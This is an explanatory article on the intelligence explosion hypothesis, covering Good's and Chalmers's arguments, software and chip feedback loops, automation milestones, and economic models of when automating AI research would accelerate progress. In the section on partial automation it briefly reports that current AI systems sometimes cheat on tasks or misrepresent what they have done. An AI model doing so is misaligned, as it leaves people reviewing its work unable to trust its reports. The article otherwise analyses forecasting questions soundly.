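# The intelligence explosion as a conditional claim: full automation of AI research and the dating of superintelligence

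## What the hypothesis claims and what it is conditional on

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, progress could speed up so much that advances which would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good put it forward in 1965. Academics mostly ignored it for decades, and the discussion went on in internet forums, popular books and workshops. By 2026 the leading AI companies were openly trying to automate their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concluded from preliminary evidence that an explosion is possible and urged governments to prepare for one. The paper has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

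Two other terms overlap with "intelligence explosion". Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. It amounts to an explosion only if it is fast. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, however quickly it reaches that level.

The hypothesis is a conditional claim about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Someone can accept it and still think this automation is fifty years off, or expect the automation next year and think little would follow. Evidence about how much research today's systems can do helps estimate whether and when the condition will be met. Separate evidence is needed on whether progress would then keep accelerating, which depends on how research responds to a large increase in the number of researchers.

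### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

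That is the whole argument, and it takes him three sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers later filled in the steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People build a machine more intelligent than any human. Call it A.
2. A more intelligent designer is a better designer, so A can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design.
3. People designed A. So A can design a machine more intelligent than A. Call it B.
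4. B stands to A as A stood to its human designers, so the same reasoning yields C, then D, and so on.

Chalmers says we should expect a sequence of ever more intelligent machines "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of".

These steps establish that each machine can improve on the one before, but not by how much, so they do not fully support Good's "unquestionably". Suppose that, on some scale of intelligence, A beats the best human by 10 points, B adds 5, C adds 2.5, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvement never stops, but no machine ever gets 20 points past the best human. Ruling this out requires a further assumption about the size of the gains, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the centre of his own analysis. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes Chalmers's 2012 formulation of this assumption,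 the "proportionality thesis" that, among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If the thesis is true, the gains do not shrink; otherwise, Good's sequence can level off.

The steps also set no time limit, so a machine that needed a century to design its successor would satisfy all of them. Chalmers therefore adds to Good's argument a separate one, the "speed explosion", which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and the designers are AI systems running on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years,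 so on paper infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Chalmers says that physical limits rule this out, though human thought is probably far from those limits. He treats intelligence gains and speed gains as logically independent, since either could happen without the other.

Good's reasoning was an if-then claim from the start. It does not address whether or when anyone will build the first ultraintelligent machine. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his separate forecast, in which he thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would come within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but its failure does not refute the if-then claim, because no one built the machine.

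Chalmers uses AI+ for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI+, that if there is AI+ there will be AI++, and therefore that there will be AI++. He calls the second premise the key claim of the intelligence explosion and says the first needs independent support. In a fuller version he adds "absent defeaters", meaning absent anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, whether a disaster, a decision not to proceed, or active prevention. He also adds loose time limits, taking "soon after" to mean within decades, though he says "within years" would not be unreasonable.

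### How the condition became weaker

Good required his machine to surpass everyone at everything, but his derivation depends only on its skill at designing machines. A machine with that skill alone, and no superiority at law, poetry or chess, would start the same sequence.

Later writers gradually moved away from Good's starting point. Chalmers starts one step lower, with AI about as intelligent as an average human, and argues separately that smarter-than-human AI (AI+) would soon follow. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also start with human-level AI. Yudkowsky focused less on the comparison with humans and more on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", where an AI system uses its thinking to develop faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking. On this view, the explosion begins when these improvements yield at least as much thinking as went into making them, whatever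 the system's level relative to humans.

Solomonoff had already considered a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers, which Chalmers mentions in a footnote as a "population explosion". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) emphasized that software, unlike a brain, can easily be copied, edited and given more memory. Copying changes what the condition has to be, because a million copies of a machine no better than a good human researcher would add a great deal, even though one would add little. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, and if they cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ.

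The modern version therefore has a much narrower condition: AI systems must be able to do every task involved in developing AI, but they need not be good at anything else. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, calls these systems AI Systems for AI R&D Automation, or ASARA.

A narrower condition is easier to meet but leaves more to prove. Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent. The modern version starts with AI that may be mediocre outside AI research, so anyone who expects it to lead to superintelligence must also believe that rapid progress in AI research turns into ability at everything else. Chan and colleagues treat this as an open question. AI systems working on AI can test a change quickly and see whether it helped, but feedback may stay slower, noisier and more expensive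 in biology and other fields that depend on the physical world.

### Automation, speed, explosion and superintelligence

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses "advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". The definition concerns progress in AI, so a boom in the wider economy would not qualify. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction in 2013, using the economist Robin Hanson's model of a world in which computers can run copies of human minds. In that model, the economy doubles within months, though no one in it is smarter than today's smartest human. The definition also depends only on the pace of progress, not on the level of ability that AI eventually reaches.

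The definition is still loose, since it covers both a threefold speed-up (two years of progress in eight months) and a 120-fold one (ten years in one month). Chan and colleagues concede that a precise operational test remains future work.

Other definitions specify the level of intelligence that an explosion reaches. In *The Singularity*, his reply to commentaries on his article of the same name, Chalmers defined an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence *to* superintelligence. Forethought's report on ASARA describes a period of very rapid and accelerating progress that results in significantly superhuman AI. Partial automation can happen without faster progress, faster progress without an explosion, and an explosion without superintelligence. But with definitions like these, anyone who shows that progress would accelerate seems to have shown that superintelligence would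 arrive.

*Partial automation without faster progress.* AI can take over a large share of a laboratory's tasks without speeding up the laboratory, for instance because everyone is waiting for computing time to run experiments. Chan and colleagues warn that success on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) can fail to carry over into real productivity. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a study by the evaluation organisation METR in which people systematically overestimated how much AI assistance was speeding them up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues stress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that making AI progress as a whole 1.7 times faster matters much more than making employees 1.7 times more productive. Research also needs computing power, and more productive employees do not increase the supply of chips.

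*Faster progress without an explosion.* The figure of 1.7 comes from Lifland and colleagues' reading of a METR estimate. METR put Anthropic's recent progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the difference. Taken at face value, 1.7 means that a year's progress takes about seven months. If the pace stayed there, progress would be permanently faster but wouldn't meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that progress jumps when AI first takes over a feedback loop, but may slow down again if each round of improvement gives too little help to the next.

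Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. The physicists drew a control rod out of Enrico Fermi's uranium pile six inches at a time, and at each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After a last pull of twelve inches, the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until they shut the pile down. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and the behaviour of uranium is not evidence about software. But the example shows that a series of real accelerations can happen without a runaway process.

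*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can keep progress accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. This falls between a speed-up and an explosion. Chan and colleagues treat it as necessary for an explosion that runs on software alone. It is not sufficient, because self-sustaining acceleration can still be gentle.

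AI progress could accelerate sharply and then slow before reaching superintelligence. In some of AI Futures Project's simulations, superintelligence follows the full automation of AI research within months. In others, the explosion fizzles, and superintelligence arrives only after computing power increases. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that a rapid burst of software progress would slow after multiplying "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better software) about a thousandfold. It roughly equates that gain to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Such a jump within a few months would be dramatic, but it would not necessarily produce a machine that outclasses every expert.

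Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion first. If progress continued at a steady rate for long enough, AI could pass the best humans at everything.

### The three feedback loops

An explosion needs a loop in which better AI makes AI better, and AI development contains several. Forethought distinguishes three.

In the software loop, AI systems improve everything about AI except the hardware: training algorithms, data, refinements made after the main training run, and ways of getting more out of a model while it runs. The improved systems then do the next round of improvement. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories make better chips. AI systems trained and run on those chips then do better chip research. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport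 materials and build and operate the factories. This increases the number of chips, and so the supply of AI labour to build more factories.

The loops differ most in how long one cycle takes. Training a new leading model takes about three months, by Forethought's estimate, and refining an existing model takes much less. Introducing a new chip technology into factories and then producing enough chips to matter takes many months, and building new factories takes years.

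The software loop's short cycles are one reason to expect it to take effect first, because companies that want fast progress have the strongest incentive to automate the work that yields results soonest. AI companies are also well placed to automate software research, since it happens entirely on computers and they can generate the training data and observe their own workflows. Chip research is harder to automate. Much of its expertise passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not build AI, its tasks are more varied, and testing a proposed improvement requires a physical experiment. Chip production requires advanced robotics, where AI has progressed relatively slowly.

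The order does not depend on software research being automated first. If AI took over software research and chip research on the same day, the software loop could run several times before factories produced the first improved chips.

Each loop has its own condition. For a software explosion, AI must replace the researchers and engineers at AI companies. If software progress alone is too weak to keep accelerating, AI must also replace hardware researchers, for what Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion. If that also falls short, AI and robots must take over the physical labour of making chips, for a "full-stack" explosion. So the familiar claim that an explosion follows the full automation of AI research is, strictly, a claim about the software loop, and refuting it would not rule out an explosion from the other two. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which the software and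 chip technology loops both prove too weak. Progress then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, speeds up as factories multiply, and eventually becomes extremely fast. In this scenario, the automation of AI research does not set off an explosion, but one happens later.

To simplify the argument, analysts often hold the stock of chips fixed when they study the software loop. Real companies would keep buying chips, and Forethought notes that the extra hardware makes an explosion more likely than a software-only analysis implies.

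### What counts as full automation

Full automation of AI research means that AI systems can do every task in developing better AI, from choosing the questions to training the models, without human researchers. Forecasters who use this definition need a test for whether it has been met, and several exist.

Forethought's test for ASARA is whether AI could substitute for any remote R&D worker at the companies that advance the state of the art. AI Futures Project uses a sequence of milestones and frames the earlier ones as staffing decisions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define the Automated Coder (AC) by whether an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers or stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland and colleagues define the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by a similar choice. The group's forecasting model defines each milestone more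 precisely, in terms that depend on "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

| Milestone | Test in words | More exact form in the group's model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | AI alone codes as productively as the human coders would without AI, on 5% of the company's computing power |
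| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | AI has the research taste of a staff in which everyone equals the top researcher, on 1% of the computing power, and also meets the AC test |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI is far beyond the company's best researcher | The gap between AI and the top researcher is twice the gap between the top and the median researcher |
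| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The same 95% of jobs, with AI twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

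The limits on computing power matter because AI that could do all of a laboratory's research, but at a thousand times the cost of its staff, would satisfy a loose reading of "full automation". It would supply hardly any extra research, so the feedback would not start.

The staffing tests compare AI alone with humans alone and leave out the mixed team that a company would employ. A company could prefer AI alone to the best human researchers alone and still do better with both, if the people caught mistakes that the AI systems kept making. AI Futures Project describes an SAR as making all human researchers obsolete, which is a stronger statement than the staffing test supports. The weaker statement is probably enough for the hypothesis, because the feedback requires only that research can go on without waiting for people.

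The definitions of the milestones have also changed. AI Futures Project's SAR once had to match a company's best researchers sped up thirtyfold and made thirty times more numerous; since December 2025 it has only had to match the researchers as they are. As late as April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues described TED-AI as "at least as good as" top experts, which became "better than" in the November post. The change to TED-AI is small, but the change to the SAR is large enough that old and new forecasts for it are of different events.

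A laboratory in which AI writes all the code and people choose the experiments shows how much the tests differ. A researcher there describes an experiment in a paragraph. The AI system builds it, runs it and returns the results, and the researcher decides what to try next.

This laboratory passes the AC test, as long as the AI works without engineers and stays within the limit on computing power. An AI that writes all the code may still need engineers. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems' share of its approved code had passed 80% by May 2026. A company could raise that share to 100% while engineers still broke the work into pieces, reviewed every change and repaired what failed. If the work would collapse without them, the company does not have an Automated Coder.

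AI research in which people still choose the experiments fails Forethought's test, because those people are R&D workers whom AI has not replaced. Whether it meets the SAR test depends on how well the AI systems would choose experiments without them. The systems might choose badly, or about as well as an ordinary member of staff. Under one AI Futures forecaster's default settings, AI reaches the research taste of the median company researcher at around the time it speeds up coding tenfold. That would not meet the SAR test, which compares AI with the best researchers in the world. TED-AI is even further off, since AI that passed the SAR test could still be poor at law or medicine.

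The laboratory has automated one of the two main skills in its research. It runs experiments faster, but how much faster it progresses depends on how long it takes to choose experiments and how much computing power they need. It has not met the hypothesis's condition of full automation, so the hypothesis has not failed if no explosion follows there.

The laboratory would instead pass the SAR test if its AI systems could choose experiments as well as the best people in the field, even if it kept people in charge because it wanted to know what it was building. This is because all these tests concern what AI could do if a company let it. An observer would see no difference in the laboratory's daily routine, and human decisions would still limit the pace of progress. In Chalmers's terms, keeping people in charge is a defeater, a decision not to use a capacity that exists, and the laboratory could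 quickly reverse it.

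## Why the onset is placed at full automation

Proponents date the start of an intelligence explosion to full automation, rather than to the point when AI does half or nine tenths of the research, for two reasons. First, any work left to people limits the pace. If AI writes all the code but people choose the experiments, faster coding soon stops helping, because choosing experiments then takes up nearly all the time. Second, companies can copy AI systems but not people, so a research staff that needs no people can grow as fast as the software improves.

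Economists have modeled both reasons. Their models support placing the onset late in the automation of research, but not specifically at 100%.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

Take a research project that people finish in 100 days without AI. Suppose that AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. The people's part then takes 100 × (1 − f) days and the AI's part takes 100 × f/s days, so the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

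1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. The table applies it to AI that works 100 times faster than people.

| Share of the work that AI does (f) | Length of the project | Speed-up | Further gain if AI becomes twice as fast again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74.3 days | 1.3 times | 0.2% |
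| 90% | 10.9 days | 9 times | 4% |
| 99% | 2.0 days | 50 times | 33% |
| 100% | 1 day | 100 times | 100% |

The first row uses the 26% of R&D work that, according to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported its AI systems completed in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. If that share measured working time, AI a hundred times faster than people would make the laboratory about a third faster, and infinitely fast AI would speed it up only slightly more.

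At 90% automation, the tenth of the work left to people takes 10 of the project's 10.9 days. Automating another nine percentage points removes nine of those ten days and makes the project more than five times faster, which is why the last few tasks matter so much. However fast AI becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share of the work. That limit is ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%, and it disappears only at 100%.

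The last column matters more for the explosion hypothesis than the speed-up does, because the feedback loop works only if better AI keeps making research faster. Doubling the AI's speed saves less than half a day out of eleven when AI does 90% of the work, but it doubles the speed of research when AI does all of it. On this arithmetic, a laboratory could be working nine times faster than before and still have almost no feedback to speed it up further.

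The formula is crude, though, and its errors do not all point the same way.

Forethought points out that people can move to the work that is left. The formula already accounts for this when a researcher does every step herself, because the remaining tenth of her work used to fill a tenth of her time and now fills most of it. But in a laboratory with separate teams, ten people might choose experiments while ninety write code. If AI replaces the ninety, the ten still choose experiments at the same pace, so each project finishes sooner but the laboratory completes no more of them in a year. It gets the tenfold gain only if the ninety programmers can choose experiments as well as the original ten.

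The formula also treats research as a fixed list of tasks, but a laboratory can change the list. If good judgement is scarce and coding is abundant, the laboratory can run twenty versions of an experiment instead of asking an expert which version is best. The Cobb–Douglas function, the simplest way economists represent this kind of substitution, gives a speed-up of s to the power f, which is 3.3, 63, 95 and 100 for the four rows of the table. At 90% automation, the laboratory goes 63 times faster instead of 9, and doubling the speed of AI adds another 87% instead of 4%. Under this function, the speed-up no longer rises sharply near full automation, which removes most of the reason for calling full automation a threshold.

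How much AI speeds up research therefore depends heavily on how far extra work on automated tasks can make up for a shortage of work on the others. The economist Jones (2025) lists three things that determine the speedup in a field: the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues say we lack data on which tasks in AI research will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

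Two further omissions make the formula too optimistic. First, AI can create work for people, because someone has to check its results. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. If people spend one day reviewing every 20 days' worth of work that AI takes over, the speed-up at 90% falls from 9 to 6.5. Second, part of any project is spent waiting for computers to run experiments, and extra labour does not shorten that wait. If the wait takes 20 of the 100 days, automating everything else cannot make the project more than five times faster.

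### A research staff made of copies

In the hypothesis, the AI's contribution grows rather than staying at the fixed speed assumed so far. While some research steps still need people, extra copies of an AI system produce results that must wait for people to complete those steps. Once no step needs people, the research workforce is the number of copies multiplied by what each copy can do, and research increases both. More efficient software runs more copies on the same chips, and better training makes each copy more capable. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model of this loop, in which the additional AI researchers find better algorithms, which then allow even more AI researchers.

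Chan and colleagues estimate that the starting number would be at least millions of researcher-equivalents. They say OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily 10 trillion tokens by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

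The assumption that such AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems might be wrong. Forethought considers a case where the first such systems need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts, about as many as the leading companies already employ. Little would therefore change until running costs fell.

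The estimate also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity goes to research, though much of it now serves customers. And it relies on token counts, which measure how long an AI system has worked rather than what it has achieved. But even if a company gave research only a tenth of its capacity, and each researcher-day took ten times as many tokens as in the central estimate, it would still have 200,000 researcher-equivalents, dozens of times the present staff.

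Progress does not grow in proportion to the number of researchers, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some problems have to be solved in order. Chan and colleagues add that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Forethought allows for this in its rough guess that AI software efficiency now doubles about every six months and will double perhaps every one or two months soon after full automation. On that guess, a workforce hundreds or thousands of times larger would make progress only three to six times faster.

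That first jump would not be an explosion by itself, but a staff of copies, unlike a merely large staff, can keep growing. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the present pace of efficiency improvements would multiply an automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, and note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They rely on estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the slower rate, a hundredfold gain takes about two years, and at the faster rate, eight months. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in price, so software improvements alone would take somewhat longer.

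### How strong the feedback has to be

A growing workforce accelerates progress only if it grows faster than the research gets harder. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for acceleration that applies at any stage of automation, including the present one.

The argument starts from a standard model of innovation in growth economics. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. Progress accelerates if A's monthly percentage growth increases as A rises. This requires a 1% rise in A to increase the flow of new improvements by more than 1%. If the flow rises by exactly 1%, A keeps growing at the same percentage rate, and if it rises by less, that rate falls.

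A higher A affects the flow of improvements in two ways. First, past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this direct effect is well below the required 1%, which is why steady progress there has taken ever more researchers. Second, more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find new algorithms. The strength of this second effect is how much capability rises with efficiency, multiplied by how much the flow rises with capability. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the two effects add up to more than 1%.

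Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.4, that capability rises by 2% for each 1% of efficiency, and that improvements rise by 0.4% for each 1% of capability. The total is 0.4 + (2 × 0.4) = 1.2, and progress accelerates. Now suppose that AI runs into tasks it cannot do, so that improvements rise by only 0.2% for each 1% of capability. The total falls to 0.4 + (2 × 0.2) = 0.8, and progress slows even though AI is still improving and helping with research.

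Full automation is not part of this condition, which could hold while people still do some of the research, provided that better AI speeds it up enough. The condition could also fail after AI has taken over all the research, if new ideas have become too hard to find or computing power is short. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject the assumption, which they trace back to Good, that full automation is sufficient.

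To compare the condition with data, they combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then says that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

To estimate the return to research, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, judging by staff numbers at the leading companies and by the stock of AI chips. The return is therefore about 1.

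The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from models' scores on many benchmarks. It treats more efficient algorithms as equivalent to more computing power for training. Across past models, each doubling of that computing power has been associated with about 4.5 more ECI points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in the formula.

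They have almost no direct evidence for the middle number, so they instead calculate how large it would have to be, which is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means one additional point on the index must raise research productivity by 15%. Four and a half such increases come to roughly a doubling, so the threshold requires research effort to double each time algorithms become twice as efficient.

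To get a rough estimate of the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed for the safety documentation of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the required 15% would have taken a roughly tenfold rise in research productivity. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop has not yet been strong enough.

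The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain because the 9% comes from a calibration they call very rough. One of the published estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% under the same formula. Other evidence would raise it. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If so, research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, which implies a lower return to research and a higher threshold.

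An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose that AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4. The average is still 9%, but the recent rate is 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their result is evidence that the feedback was too weak on average up to mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about any particular month.

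They describe another way to estimate the middle number, one that connects the condition to the share of work that AI does. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much its research depends on them. Multiplying that share by the value of a better AI researcher, relative to more copies of the old one, gives the response of research effort to capability. Older estimates imply that one point on the index is worth 15% to 30% more copies. The response would then reach 0.15 only if running AI researchers took up between half and all of the research budget.

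On these numbers, the threshold view looks about right in practice, because a company that spends more than half its budget on AI researchers has probably automated most of its research. But a company that has fully automated its research would still fail the condition if experiments took up more than half of its budget. Companies have not published what they spend on AI researchers, and the estimates of what a point is worth date from 2023, so the calculation does little more than show how the quantities are related.

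### From labour uplift to faster progress

The fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff is a labour uplift, meaning how many times more productive AI makes the people who do the research. The acceleration factor, meaning how many times faster overall AI progress is than in an earlier period, is normally much smaller. The main reason, given by Cunningham and colleagues, is that labour is only one input to research.

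Anthropic has reported that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose that a researcher spends half her time coding, and that code can partly substitute for her other work in the way described above. Eight times as much code then makes her about 2.8 times as productive, the square root of eight. If half of that code is padding, she has only four times as much useful code as before and is twice as productive. The gain is smaller still if some of the code is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, though help with reading, planning and analysis would increase it.

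Research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity does. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and most of the rest went on computing power. If salaries' share of the cost reflects how much the work depends on people, making researchers 2.8 times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 1.4 (the cube root of 2.8).

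AI also improves because companies train their models with more computing power, and faster algorithm research does not speed up that growth. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If an eightfold increase in code makes algorithmic progress 1.4 times faster while compute growth stays the same, AI progress as a whole becomes about 1.2 times faster. Starting from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, the same steps give a 1.6-fold increase in research effort and make overall progress 1.25 times faster.

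These steps may shrink the effect too much. On the same assumptions, the acceleration factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues drew from METR's estimate would require a labour uplift of about 19, far above any that researchers report. Either that estimate is too high, or AI helps in ways that the calculation leaves out, such as producing training data or making experiments cheaper. The fixed one-third share is also doubtful when the uplift is large, because companies would reorganise their research around cheap labour. The order of the figures is more certain than their size, with code output highest, then labour uplift, then the acceleration factor.

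Full automation makes labour abundant but not computing power, so a workforce a thousand times larger may still raise the pace of progress by a much smaller factor.

### Tasks that resist automation

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that an explosion does not require every human research task to be automated, even if a single remaining task is enough to cap the speed-up. They call growth explosive if the growth rate itself keeps rising. They model an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Automating research strengthens both this technological feedback between sectors and an economic feedback in which higher output pays for more research.

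Because advances in one sector speed up progress in others, the sectors can accelerate together even if none could alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 1% advance in either software or hardware raises the flow of new improvements by 0.7% in its own field and 0.5% in the other. If only one field advances by 1%, its flow of improvements rises by only 0.7%, and its growth slows. If both advance by 1%, the flow in each rises by 0.7% + 0.5% = 1.2%, and both accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues restate the general condition by putting all such effects into a table and calculating its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how much an advance grows as it passes round the whole network. Acceleration sustains itself when this eigenvalue exceeds 1.

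The same economists state the condition in terms of money in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column for general readers. AI has to replace labour in only some tasks, and growth is explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar in output.

In the model's headline scenario, software research is fully automated, other activities are automated by only 5%, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the date marks the time by which the model must break down. The scenario shows how little automation the rest of the economy might need, but it assumes full automation of software research and so doesn't cover a case where that automation stalls at 95%.

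In the model, tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough. The formula for partial automation helps to explain why. Suppose that AI does 90% of research tasks this year, 99% next year and 99.9% the year after, and does them so quickly that the time it takes is negligible. The maximum speed-up rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, even though people still have some tasks to do. If automation stalls at 99%, the speed-up cannot exceed 100. Explosive growth therefore depends on AI continuing to take over the remaining tasks, and a laboratory may never need to automate all of them.

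Chan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this model, call the evidence indirect. The model shows that an explosion could in principle occur despite bottlenecks. It cannot show that the last tasks will be automated quickly, and these may well take the longest, since companies automate the easy tasks first.

Cunningham and colleagues describe what happens when AI automates some research tasks but not the rest. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress speeds up at first. But even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, the total would only halve, and any further reduction would have to come from the other process. They call this temporary speedup a growth spurt. A growth spurt can also end because a technique approaches its natural limit. For example, if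 the low-level code that runs on the chips already uses them at 50% efficiency, better code can at most double that efficiency. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as with making existing models run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes many.

An observer could not tell a growth spurt from the beginning of an explosion by the pace of progress alone. They would also need to know which parts of the research AI was speeding up, and whether the other parts were about to become the bottleneck.

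### Acceleration before the threshold

If research speeds up with every task that AI takes over, full automation is the end of a process that began much earlier. Chan and colleagues point out that technologies have long fed back into their own development, as when better chips run better tools for designing chips. AI changes the share of the work that each advance speeds up. Forethought, whose report uses full automation as its threshold, also expects progress to accelerate before that point.

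Ord (2026) takes the gradualist view furthest, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He focuses on the generation time, which is how long the feedback loop takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. While people do all the research, AI improves at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls from human speed towards machine speed, and the rate of improvement rises. Eventually the generation time reaches a minimum, because experiments and training runs cannot be shortened indefinitely. AI then improves at a constant, very high rate until it approaches some upper limit.

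In Ord's account, progress accelerates mostly *during* automation. Once AI does all the research, progress is extremely fast but no longer speeds up. He presents this as one plausible course among several. It requires each round of improvement to raise AI's ability by a fixed proportion, and the generation time to stop falling well before AI reaches its upper limit.

A simple example shows how much the gradualist and threshold views have in common. Suppose the share of research that AI does rises evenly from zero to 100% over ten years, and AI is again 100 times faster than people at whatever it does. By the formula, research goes twice as fast after five years, 9 times as fast after nine, 50 times as fast about five weeks before the end, and 100 times as fast at the end. The speed rises without a jump, but about half of the total increase comes in the last five weeks. The first nine years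 bring about as much progress as 22 years at the original pace, and the tenth year brings about as much as 24.

A gradualist would be right that progress in this example had been accelerating for a decade and that anyone could have predicted the outcome. A defender of the threshold would also be right that nothing before the final year resembled what came at the end. They agree that this happens because human work limits the speed of research until very little of that work is left.

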